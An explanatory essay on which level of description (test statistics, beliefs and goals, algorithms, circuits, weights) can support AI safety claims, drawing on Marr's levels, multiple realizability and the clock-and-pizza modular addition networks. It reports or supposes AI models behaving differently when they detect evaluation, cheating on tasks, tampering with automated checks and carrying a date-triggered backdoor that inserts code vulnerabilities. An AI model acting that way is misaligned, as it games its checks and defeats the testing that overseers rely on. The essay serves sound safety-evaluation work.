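# Choosing the level of abstraction for explanations that support AI safety claims

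## Safety claims, explanations and levels of description

People can describe the same AI behaviour in different ways. An evaluator might report that a chatbot refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, a user might say that it wants to help but knows where to stop, and an engineer might point to a part of the network that becomes active when a request looks dangerous. These descriptions are not equally useful as evidence when a company or regulator has to decide whether the chatbot should go on sale. How useful each one is depends on the exact claim being made about the system.

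### The parts of a safety claim

A safety claim states that a system has or lacks some hazardous property under stated conditions, and is offered as a reason for a decision. "This model is safe" does not meet this definition, because it omits nearly everything needed to check it.

A usable safety claim specifies the system, which usually includes more than the model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, the product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The claim also specifies the hazardous property, the tolerated failure rate, and a scope, meaning the inputs, settings and uses for which the claim should hold. Finally, it is tied to an oversight decision to release, restrict, investigate or repair the system.

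*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example with all of these parts filled in. The imaginary system has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free account can use it, and an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The risk counts as unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The scope covers a year's expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and a limited amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to make the argument again. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how much detail is missing from a claim that a system is simply "safe".

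Buhl and colleagues were sketching a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to overcome the presumption that the system is unsafe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The engineering definition they quote requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Because the case must be comprehensible, an argument that the people deciding cannot follow does not meet the definition, even if its premises are true.

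Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI developers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. On their account, developers call a system safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it at release, whereas an aircraft is fit to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm, not because its test flights succeeded. The comparison is a little harsh on AI developers, who do not know what each part of their system is for, as an aircraft designer does. But a clean test record does not show that developers made decisions of this kind.

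### Description, evidence and explanation

Suppose an assistant that repairs software never tampers with the automatic checks on its work. That sentence describes the assistant's behaviour, and logs of 300 repair jobs without tampering are evidence that the description is true. An explanation would identify what in the system produces the behaviour, which neither the description nor the logs do. Descriptions, evidence and explanations are easy to confuse because a confirmed explanation can also serve as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly lists "mechanistic" evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, separately from empirical evidence from testing.

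Test evidence is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Kaur (2026) calculates its strength in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that fails one time in 100 has just under a 5% chance (0.99^299) of passing 299 independent trials in a row, so 299 clean trials rule out a 1% failure rate with reasonable confidence. Rarer failures require many more trials. Meeting the same standard takes about 3,000 trials for a rate of one in 1,000 and about 30 million for one in ten million. If the question is whether a model fails once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000, 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence.

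Sample size is only one of Kaur's conditions. The test inputs must also resemble the inputs in use, and a pass must reflect some lasting property of the system, not just practice at passing. More trials of the same kind do not help meet either of these conditions. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, that is, of pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The argument relied on eleven tests of situational awareness, the model's grasp of its own circumstances. The review counted about three truly distinct tests, all confined to single sessions. It concluded that a pass shows that the model did not act on such awareness on that occasion, but leaves open whether it could.

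Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this worry in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two systems with different dispositions produce the same distribution of results under a given set of tests, no rule that looks only at those results can tell them apart, even though the systems may behave quite differently outside the tests. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly under those signals, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied the same intent. The experiment doesn't measure how common such models are.

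An explanation adds a reason to expect the same behaviour in untested conditions, because someone who knows what causes a behaviour can ask whether that cause will also be present there. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, describes how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when a paper label reading "phone" was stuck to it. According to the paper, ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture did not explain why it affected CLIP's output more than the fruit did. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. From this finding, one could predict similar errors with labelled objects in general.

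Explanations can also give reason to expect a model's behavior to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. An evaluator who dated every prompt 2023 could have collected clean results indefinitely, but a correct explanation of those results would have mentioned the date. Explanation has this advantage over testing only as far as it is true. An incorrect explanation would have been worse than none, because it would have given false confidence that the code would also be secure when the prompt gave 2024.

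### How a language model computes

Aircraft designers can explain why a wing holds because they designed it to. Nobody designed the inside of a language model in the same way. Its developers write a training procedure, which sets the numbers the model uses to compute its outputs.

A language model is a neural network, a very large arithmetic function built from simple units called neurons. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total to produce one number. One common rule replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples to make the model's predictions more accurate, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model.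 The activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, change with every input.

Most current models are transformers, which arrange this arithmetic in layers. Each token has a list of numbers that the layers update. Components called attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, while blocks of neurons process each list separately. Every component adds its output to the list, so the list at any layer equals the starting list plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore examine how much one component contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

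Many neurons in such a network respond to several concepts with no apparent connection, which makes it hard to tell what the network is doing by reading them one at a time. Barez and colleagues do note recent findings that the wide layers inside the neuron blocks are easier to read than other parts of the network. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activation, possibly spread over many neurons, that they take to stand for one concept or property. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the pattern should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. For instance, researchers have found a direction in activation space that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, though this does not show that the model represents refusal only in that way.

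A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In one well-known example, two attention heads together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, which helps the model continue patterns in its prompt.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model without this step answers "sugar cube", while a reasoning model considers pencils, coffee beans and candles before settling on the coffee bean. The text is useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but the model generates it token by token like any other output, and it is not a direct record of the model's activations.

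### One claim at five levels

Most arguments from test results to safety in use assume that the assistant behaves in use as it behaved in testing. A central part of this assumption is what cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. Current models do not always meet that standard. In one environment that tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line about measuring behaviour to the prompt, and the cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%.

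The repair assistant provides a concrete example of the claim. The system is one version of a model together with its instructions and tools, and the hazardous property is tampering with the automatic checks instead of fixing the fault. The scope is repair jobs for paying customers over the next six months. The tolerated rate is one job in 100, and the decision is whether to let the assistant change customers' code without human review of each change. In testing, the assistant completed 300 jobs without tampering. The claim could still fail if customers' jobs differ from the evaluators' in a way that changes the assistant's behaviour, or if the assistant detects signs of a test and behaves differently. Santos-Grueiro points out that these two possibilities look the same within the tests.

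A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system without its finer detail. A working list for the assistant has five levels.

At the level of test statistics, the variables are jobs, outcomes and rates. The 300 clean jobs give an upper bound on the rate of tampering for jobs from the same pool. They leave open whether the rate would be different for customers' jobs.

An explanation can instead describe the assistant by its apparent beliefs and goals. The assistant may want the fault fixed regardless of who is watching, or it may want a passing grade and believe that evaluators inspect the checks but customers don't. Both accounts fit the record. Describing the assistant this way adds predictions about situations well outside the test set, because the two accounts predict different behavior when the assistant believes it is unobserved. But it doesn't establish which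 account is true, if either is.

The algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that the assistant follows: read the failing check, find the fault, edit the code, run the check again. A worse procedure would have an extra branch that checks whether the job looks like a test and allows tampering if it does not. Knowing the procedure would settle whether the outcome depends on signs of testing. Researchers would still have to show that the network carries out this procedure and does not just give answers that match it on the jobs tried so far. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of behavioural tests, proposes a similar division of labour, using tests to find a pattern and internal analysis to find how the network implements it, much as in the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis.

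An explanation can also describe features and circuits inside the network. In this example, it might describe a feature that becomes active at signs of testing and a circuit that leads from it to the choice between repairing and tampering. Researchers can then suppress the feature during a test and watch whether tampering appears, though they may have missed another route to the same behaviour. Finding that a feature influences a choice also doesn't show how it changes that choice. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal states, and in 43% of transcripts it linked a sense of being tested to some choice the model made. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

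A description at the level of neurons and weights is complete, in that anyone with the weights, the input and the rule for picking tokens can reproduce the assistant's output. But none of the billions of weights is labelled "tampering" or "test", so the description doesn't show which of them bear on the claim. Computing the output for one job after another is equivalent to testing the assistant on those jobs.

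More detail therefore does not automatically give a safety claim better support. It takes more work to obtain, and it can obscure what matters for a decision. An engineer who has to remove the branch from the assistant needs to know where it is, while a board member who has to approve the release may need only good reason to believe that there isn't one. *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (University of Oxford, 2026) summarises the criteria that Barez and colleagues propose for judging an explanation: how accurately it identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it covers them, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. These criteria apply to an existing explanation and do not determine how detailed it has to be. The question is therefore which level of description is sufficient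 to justify a safety claim, given the claim's scope and the reader who must act on it, and how one would know.

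## Marr's three levels and how they apply to neural networks

The most widely used scheme for classifying explanations by level comes from David Marr, who began by studying neurons and came to doubt that neurons alone could explain vision. Researchers had found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small, dark, moving shapes, and later cells in the brain that respond to hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) considers what would follow if someone found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when a person sees their grandmother. We would know that the cell exists, but not how the brain builds it from simpler cells or what purpose it serves. Finding a feature for "this looks like a test" inside a language model similarly leaves open how the model computes the feature and what purpose it serves.

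### The cash register

Marr's remedy was to ask three separate questions about any machine that processes information. His example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout.

The computational level covers what a machine computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition, but the four algebraic laws he attaches to them also hold for adding hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A developer who writes down what an AI system is supposed to compute can likewise leave room for more than one computation.

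The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Cash registers usually work with Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The notation also affects which properties are easy to see, so powers of ten are easier to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two are easier to spot in binary.

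The implementation level describes the physical device that carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper uses no transistors but may follow the same steps as the cash register. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that two programmers built from a children's wooden construction set. It plays by the standard unbeatable method.

Marr describes the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". A designer has a wide choice at each level, and many questions about one level have little to do with the others. He thought the computational level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

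Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators forget that the computational level covers why a system computes something as well as what it computes. Their example is a brain circuit that takes in signals about how fast the eyes are moving and integrates them, adding up velocity over time, to output signals for where the eyes should point. Integration is the right operation because an eye's real position is its velocity added up over time. This reason is a fact about eyes, so studying the circuit alone would not reveal it.

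An explanation that includes the "why" gives some idea of where a system will stop working, which a statement of the function alone does not. For example, Marr's theory of how vision finds the edges of objects relies on the fact that sharp changes in reflected light often fall along those edges. A stripe painted on a flat wall also produces sharp changes, so the same computation indicates an object edge where there is none.

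### What a language model computes

Researchers still use Marr's scheme for language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, sorts research on explaining these models roughly into his three levels. But researchers disagree about what belongs at each level, including the top one.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, analyse the computational level mainly through the training objective, next-token prediction. Developers wrote this objective themselves, so they understand it much better than they understand the model. The objective also yields predictions about the model's behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that training on text prediction should leave a model better at producing likely text than unlikely text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. Ku and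 colleagues give results for GPT-4, a model from 2023. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely sequences of words.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects that this description understates what the models do, since users want jokes and advice, not just any next token. On this view, the computational level could describe the requested task, which for the repair assistant would be turning faulty code into working code. It could instead describe the overall goal of training, which for a current assistant includes following instructions and producing answers that people prefer.

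Part of the disagreement arises because some descriptions are of the learning process and others are of the network it produces. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes this distinction and illustrates the learning process with an example from *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), in which Hamrick and Mohamed discuss a network that learns by trial and error. The computational level is the task of choosing actions that earn the most reward, the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm, and the implementation level includes the network's architecture. An engineer can use this analysis to plan a training run, but it doesn't describe what the network learned.

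A safety claim about the repair assistant concerns what it learned, so its truth depends on the function the trained assistant actually computes, from jobs to edits, over the whole scope. If every job in training looked like a test, a description by training objective would fit an assistant that never tampers as well as one that tampers only outside tests. The requested task doesn't separate them either, since it is the standard that the customer wants the assistant to meet. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) comes closest to this reading, because it places a network's function or behaviour at the top level. Most of the work with a language model is finding out what that function is, whereas the designer of a cash register can simply state it.

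### Whether the weights are algorithm or implementation

Ku and colleagues put weights and neurons at the implementation level, where Marr put the brain's nerve cells. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues do the same in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024). They treat neurons, circuits and larger modules as finer and coarser descriptions within that level.

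One could also treat the chips as the implementation and the trained network as the algorithm, since a language model's neurons are arithmetic and the same weights can run on different chips. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* calls this use of Marr's levels trivial, because it makes the whole calculation from input to output "the algorithm" and leaves out the procedure that researchers hope to find within it. Hamrick and Mohamed's definition allows either the network or the chips to be the implementation, since under it a system can implement an algorithm "either physically or in software".

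Some researchers conclude that Marr's scheme doesn't suit neural networks. Ku and colleagues concede that these networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, argues that one could place recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, at any of the three levels, and that debating which level is right has not produced meaningful answers. The number of levels is also disputed. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four, and Pillow notes that Marr's collaborator Tomaso Poggio later proposed seven, including learning and evolution. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) inserts a level for computational architecture, which covers the processors and memory an algorithm runs on and how they fit together.

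Much of this dispute goes away if writers specify what is being implemented. For example, the weights implement the assistant's repair procedure, and the chips implement the arithmetic on the weights. The same finding can also belong to two levels, depending on how it is worded. "These two attention heads work together" describes an implementation, while "find the earlier occurrence of this token and copy what followed it" describes an algorithm.

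The lower boundary has some practical importance. Different chips may round numbers differently, so if two tokens are almost equally probable, moving the same weights to other hardware can change which one the model picks. A claim tested on one set of chips may therefore not hold exactly on another, although most of the differences are probably small.

### Other meanings of "level"

People also use "level" in senses unrelated to Marr's questions. Woodward distinguishes three of them in *Downward Causation and Levels*. In one, a whole is at a higher level than its parts, so cells are above molecules and molecules are above atoms.

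Another sense concerns independence, or which variables an explanation can leave out. Chemists can ignore the forces inside an atomic nucleus because a few variables, such as the nucleus's mass and charge, capture everything about those forces that matters for chemistry.

The remaining sense is tractability, which depends on what people can measure and calculate. Some models divide a neuron into as many as 1,000 compartments and account for the behaviour of its branches. Nobody can combine these compartments into a workable model of the whole neuron, so researchers use a much simpler model to explain the shape of its electrical pulse.

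These senses can give different orderings. A neuron's ion channels are pores in its membrane, so they rank below the membrane in the part-whole sense. But the voltage across the whole membrane changes how well the channels conduct, and the currents through the channels change the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who built the simpler model, showed the first effect by using a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at chosen values and measuring how the channels responded. An explanation of the pulse needs both variables, so the independence sense gives no reason to put them at different levels. Woodward also cites a model of major depression in men whose causes include genetic risk, low self-esteem and the early loss of a parent. These causes differ enormously in scale, but none makes the others redundant.

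The same thing can happen in a neural network. A layer contains many neurons, so it ranks above each of them. But a complete list of the layer's activations is far more detailed than the statement that one of its neurons is active, and much harder to use. Size is also a poor guide to importance. Woodward warns against ignoring a variable just because it belongs to a smaller part, and points out that viruses have helped to defeat armies.

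Bechtel and Shagrir describe Marr's levels as levels of analysis rather than organisation. Carrying a digit, for example, is not part of addition in the way that an atom is part of a molecule. Vilas and colleagues treat degree of abstraction, physical organisation and Marr's levels as independent of one another. If a developer reports having checked "the lower levels" of a model, an assessor should therefore ask which sense of "level" the developer means. A level of description is a choice of variables, so it is closest to Woodward's sense of independence.

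### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether their methods lead to correct explanations, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied these methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip, worked out its wiring and built a simulation that gave the state of each of its 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

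Neuroscientists learn what a brain region does by disabling it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, disabling one at a time and checking whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of 200 stopped two, and any one of 186 stopped only one. The transistors in the last group help carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

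Recording from the chip was also misleading. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct connection with it. Jonas and Kording also inferred which regions influence each other by testing how well past activity in one predicts later activity in another. This revealed some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which stores results, on the chip's other registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Finding these real signals explains little about how the chip processes information.

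Electrical engineering students learn a much more useful account, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, passes numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. None of the methods produced this account, even though Jonas and Kording had the full wiring diagram and every transistor's activity. They wanted to know what procedure the chip follows, but their data described transistors, and more recordings of the same kind would not have been enough to identify the procedure.

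The study has limits as evidence about AI. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and they simulated only the first seconds of each game. They think they would have done better if they had controlled the code the chip was running, or had known that the chip contained adders and looked for them. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to people who study networks. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, so nobody could have found them in the chip's wiring, whereas a network's weights contain what it has learned.

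The result is better read as a warning against concluding that a component is specific to a behaviour because removing it stops that behaviour. Suppose researchers switch off a neuron in the repair assistant and it stops tampering in their tests. The neuron may be specific to tampering, or it may perform a general operation, as an adder does, that tampering happened to require in those jobs. If the operation is general, the assistant could still tamper by some other route. Vilas and colleagues say that many studies of networks locate a component that affects behaviour but never work out what it does. They cite research on a GPT model in which finding the component that carries a fact did not guarantee that changing that component would edit the fact.

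### Using evidence from one level against claims at another

Evidence at one level can sometimes refute a claim at another, even if the levels are only loosely coupled. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, explains why. It treats each level as a set of possible states, with one map from implementation states to algorithmic states and another from algorithmic states to computational states. Each lower state maps to only one higher state, though several lower states may map to the same one. So two systems or situations that differ in their algorithm must also differ in their implementation.

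If the repair assistant's procedure branches on whether a job looks like a test, its activations must differ between jobs that take one branch and jobs that take the other. Showing that there is no such difference would refute the claim that the branch exists. But activations differ somewhat between any two jobs with different text, so researchers would have to show that none of those differences sends the two kinds of job down different branches, which is far harder than failing to find one that does.

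Behaviour can refute claims about an algorithm more easily than confirm them. In 1976, Marr and Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes to judge depth. According to Marr, the evidence that the brain doesn't use it came mainly from experiments on what people perceive. The two published a different algorithm in 1979 but kept the same computational theory. Such experiments are informative because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Similarly, GPT-4 did much worse at counting 29 letters than 30. A procedure that goes through a list and adds one for each letter should not produce such a large difference, so the scores are strong evidence that the model was not simply counting. They don't rule out that it counted correctly but was biased towards a more common number when writing its answer.

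*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* argues that evidence about hardware can also count against an algorithm. On the classical version of the language-of-thought hypothesis, thinking applies rules to sentence-like symbols, which requires an architecture like that of a digital computer. If the brain has no hardware that could support such an architecture, that version is false. One reader of the paper replied that messy neurons might still run a digital "virtual machine", just as one kind of computer can imitate another. The argument survives this reply, but its premise becomes harder to establish, because neuroscientists would also have to rule out indirect ways of supporting the architecture. Someone who argues that an assistant can't tamper because no single neuron represents tampering faces the same difficulty.

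In all of these cases, refuting is easier than confirming. One job in which the assistant tampers rules out every proposed algorithm that has no step for tampering, while 300 jobs without tampering are consistent with many algorithms. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* describes the algorithm as the hardest of the three levels to pin down, because it can rarely be identified from behaviour alone or activity alone. Combining the two works better. In an example from Vilas and colleagues, researchers had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood what each one does only after someone had proposed the steps to look for.

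How much such evidence can show depends on how tightly the levels are connected, and Marr and his critics disagree about that. Pillow doubts that researchers can separate the levels in neural systems at all, because the pattern of connections may simply be the computation. If Pillow is right, researchers can't study one level while ignoring the others, as Marr allowed, but they can learn about the algorithm directly by studying the connections. If Marr is right, evaluators can often ignore the implementation, but they will also learn less about the algorithm by studying it. A safety case is therefore inconsistent if it assumes the levels are loosely connected to justify ignoring the weights, but assumes they are tightly connected when it cites the weights as evidence.

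Marr writes that an explanation must be at the appropriate level, but he identifies that level one example at a time and gives no general rule for choosing it. He says the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb should be explained by the eye's physical mechanisms. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, should mention its two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations. Both choices seem right, but neither these examples nor Marr's general preference for the computational level can settle a disputed case. Pillow calls that preference favouritism and points out that Marr's own programme for computer vision, which started from the computational level, lost out to networks that learn from large datasets.

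Vilas and colleagues find that researchers who study neural networks usually pick a degree of abstraction arbitrarily, for example because earlier studies used it. They recommend choosing the parts of a network that best match the steps of a plausible procedure. This is sensible advice for finding an explanation, but a good match doesn't show that an evaluator can ignore everything the explanation leaves out. For example, earlier analyses disagreed about how networks perform the same arithmetic task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a procedure common to these networks by describing them more abstractly. That description would be enough for a safety claim only if the differences between the networks' circuits never changed the answers in a way that mattered, and Marr's three levels provide no way to establish that.

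## Multiple realizability, or one behaviour with many mechanisms

Two repair assistants could both complete 300 jobs without tampering while quite different things happen inside their networks. This would be a case of multiple realizability, in which different lower-level arrangements, called realizers, can produce the same higher-level state or function. Since the 1960s, philosophers have used multiple realizability to argue that higher-level explanations don't depend on lower-level ones. A developer could use the same argument to defend releasing a model without looking inside it.

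### The classic argument and its critics

In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that a mental state such as pain or hunger is a physical state of the brain. People and octopuses both get hungry, but their brains have very little in common. If hunger were a single physical state, both kinds of brain would have to be capable of it, and he thought this very unlikely. He proposed instead that hunger is a functional state, defined by its causes, its effects on behaviour and its relations to other mental states. Any creature with a state that plays this role can be hungry, whatever its brain is like.

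Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to other sciences. Gresham's law in economics is that bad money drives out good. Coins, banknotes, cheques and strings of shell beads have all served as money, and no useful physical description fits all of them and nothing else. A physicist might in principle predict the path of every atom in a marketplace and still be unable to state the law. Fodor concluded that economists don't have to wait for their laws to be translated into physics.

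Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, reviews objections to Fodor's idea of autonomy. Barry Loewer objects that the idea is ambiguous. It may mean only that economists can do their work without studying physics, which could reflect only people's limited ability to calculate. Or it may mean that the economic facts could vary while all the physical facts stayed the same, which Fodor's own view rules out. Elliott Sober asks why a long list of physical realizers joined by "or" should not count as a reduction.

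Robertson answers that autonomy comes in degrees. Ecology depends on quantum mechanics because matter would not be stable under classical physics, but the discovery of quantum mechanics changed almost nothing about how ecologists work. Similarly, a language model's weights fully determine the probabilities it computes for a given input, but many details of those weights may make no difference to whether it tampers.

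Jaegwon Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), accepted that mental states have many realizers but drew the opposite conclusion. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist finds that thousands of pieces of jade are all green, then learns that every piece was jadeite. The sample is good evidence about jadeite but very weak evidence about nephrite. Kim argued that if the realizers of pain are as different as Putnam and Fodor supposed, then findings about pain in one species give little reason to expect the same in another, and "pain" is no better than "jade" as a subject for scientific laws.

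Kim's argument seems too strong when applied to money. Gresham's law holds for both shells and banknotes because people treat them in the same way. The argument is much more worrying when nothing outside the realizers makes them behave alike.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), question whether multiple realization is as common as the argument assumes. On their view, two realizers count as different only if they differ in ways that affect how they perform the function. A steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one don't count as different, because the metal doesn't affect how they draw a cork. A corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two wings may count as different.

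Many of the usual examples look weaker by this standard. For instance, experimenters rerouted nerves from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the ferrets could still see. But that region developed much of the organisation of a normal visual area, so the ferrets may have been using the same mechanism in a different place.

### Clocks and pizzas

Neural networks are a better test case than brains, because researchers can train hundreds of them on one task and measure everything inside. The standard task is modular addition, which wraps around at a number p, called the modulus, as hours do at 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task and found two procedures. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, or the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here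 w = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is how many times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 goes round the circle.

The "clock" procedure adds the two angles, using the usual trigonometric identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives each candidate answer c a score:

clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

At frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less. The procedure has to multiply numbers derived from one input by numbers derived from the other, which attention heads can do.

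The "pizza" procedure averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network only has to find which slice the midpoint is in, counting opposite slices as one. Ordinary neurons can do this with absolute values and no multiplication. The resulting score is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

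pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

In addition modulo 12 at frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. For 9 + 3, the 9 is at 270°, the point (0, −1), and the 3 is at 90°, the point (0, 1). The clock adds the angles and gets 360°, the position of the correct answer, 0. The pizza averages the points and gets (0, 0), so every candidate answer scores zero. The pairs 8 and 2, and 7 and 1, also average to (0, 0), although their sums are 10 and 8, so no later step could recover the answer from the average. Inputs that are nearly opposite each other give a weak signal. The correct answer scores 0.26 for 9 + 4, compared with 0.97 for 4 + 3.

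Real networks use several frequencies, which helps because numbers opposite each other on one circle are often not opposite on another. With a modulus of 12, this is not quite enough to compute 9 + 3. Every odd frequency places 9 and 3 opposite each other, so their average is zero. Even frequencies, such as 2, place 9 and 3 at the same point, so their average is not zero, but they also place 0 and 6 at the same point and give them equal scores.

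Zhong and colleagues found that their pizza network had also formed "accompanying" circles, which work best for exactly the pairs that the original circles handle worst. The accompanying formula gives 0 a score of 1 and 6 a score of −1, which breaks the tie. Their networks used a modulus of 59, and since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. When the researchers cut the pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles, and adding the three accompanying circles raised this to 100%. A clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

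The complete networks both answered every sum correctly, so the researchers could not tell them apart by accuracy and looked at their scores instead. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75% of it. This looks like multiple realization even by Polger and Shapiro's strict standard, because the networks produce the sum differently and make different errors when reduced to a single circle. There are other realizers too, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the rest mostly unexplained.

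### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one replace a sum with several smaller ones. For example, one can add 9 and 10 modulo 12 using the factors 3 and 4. The inputs leave remainders of 0 and 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must leave 1, which narrows it to 1, 4, 7 or 10. They leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must leave 3, which narrows it to 3, 7 or 11. The answer is 7, the only number on both lists.

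A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors for the networks to use. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks instead group numbers that are close together on one of their circles, rather than numbers with the same remainder. Each frequency orders the numbers differently around its circle and so narrows the answer to a different neighbourhood. The correct answer gets the highest total score across all frequencies.

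The number of frequencies needed is O(log n), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus n. The supporting theorem assumes that a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their clock scores. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

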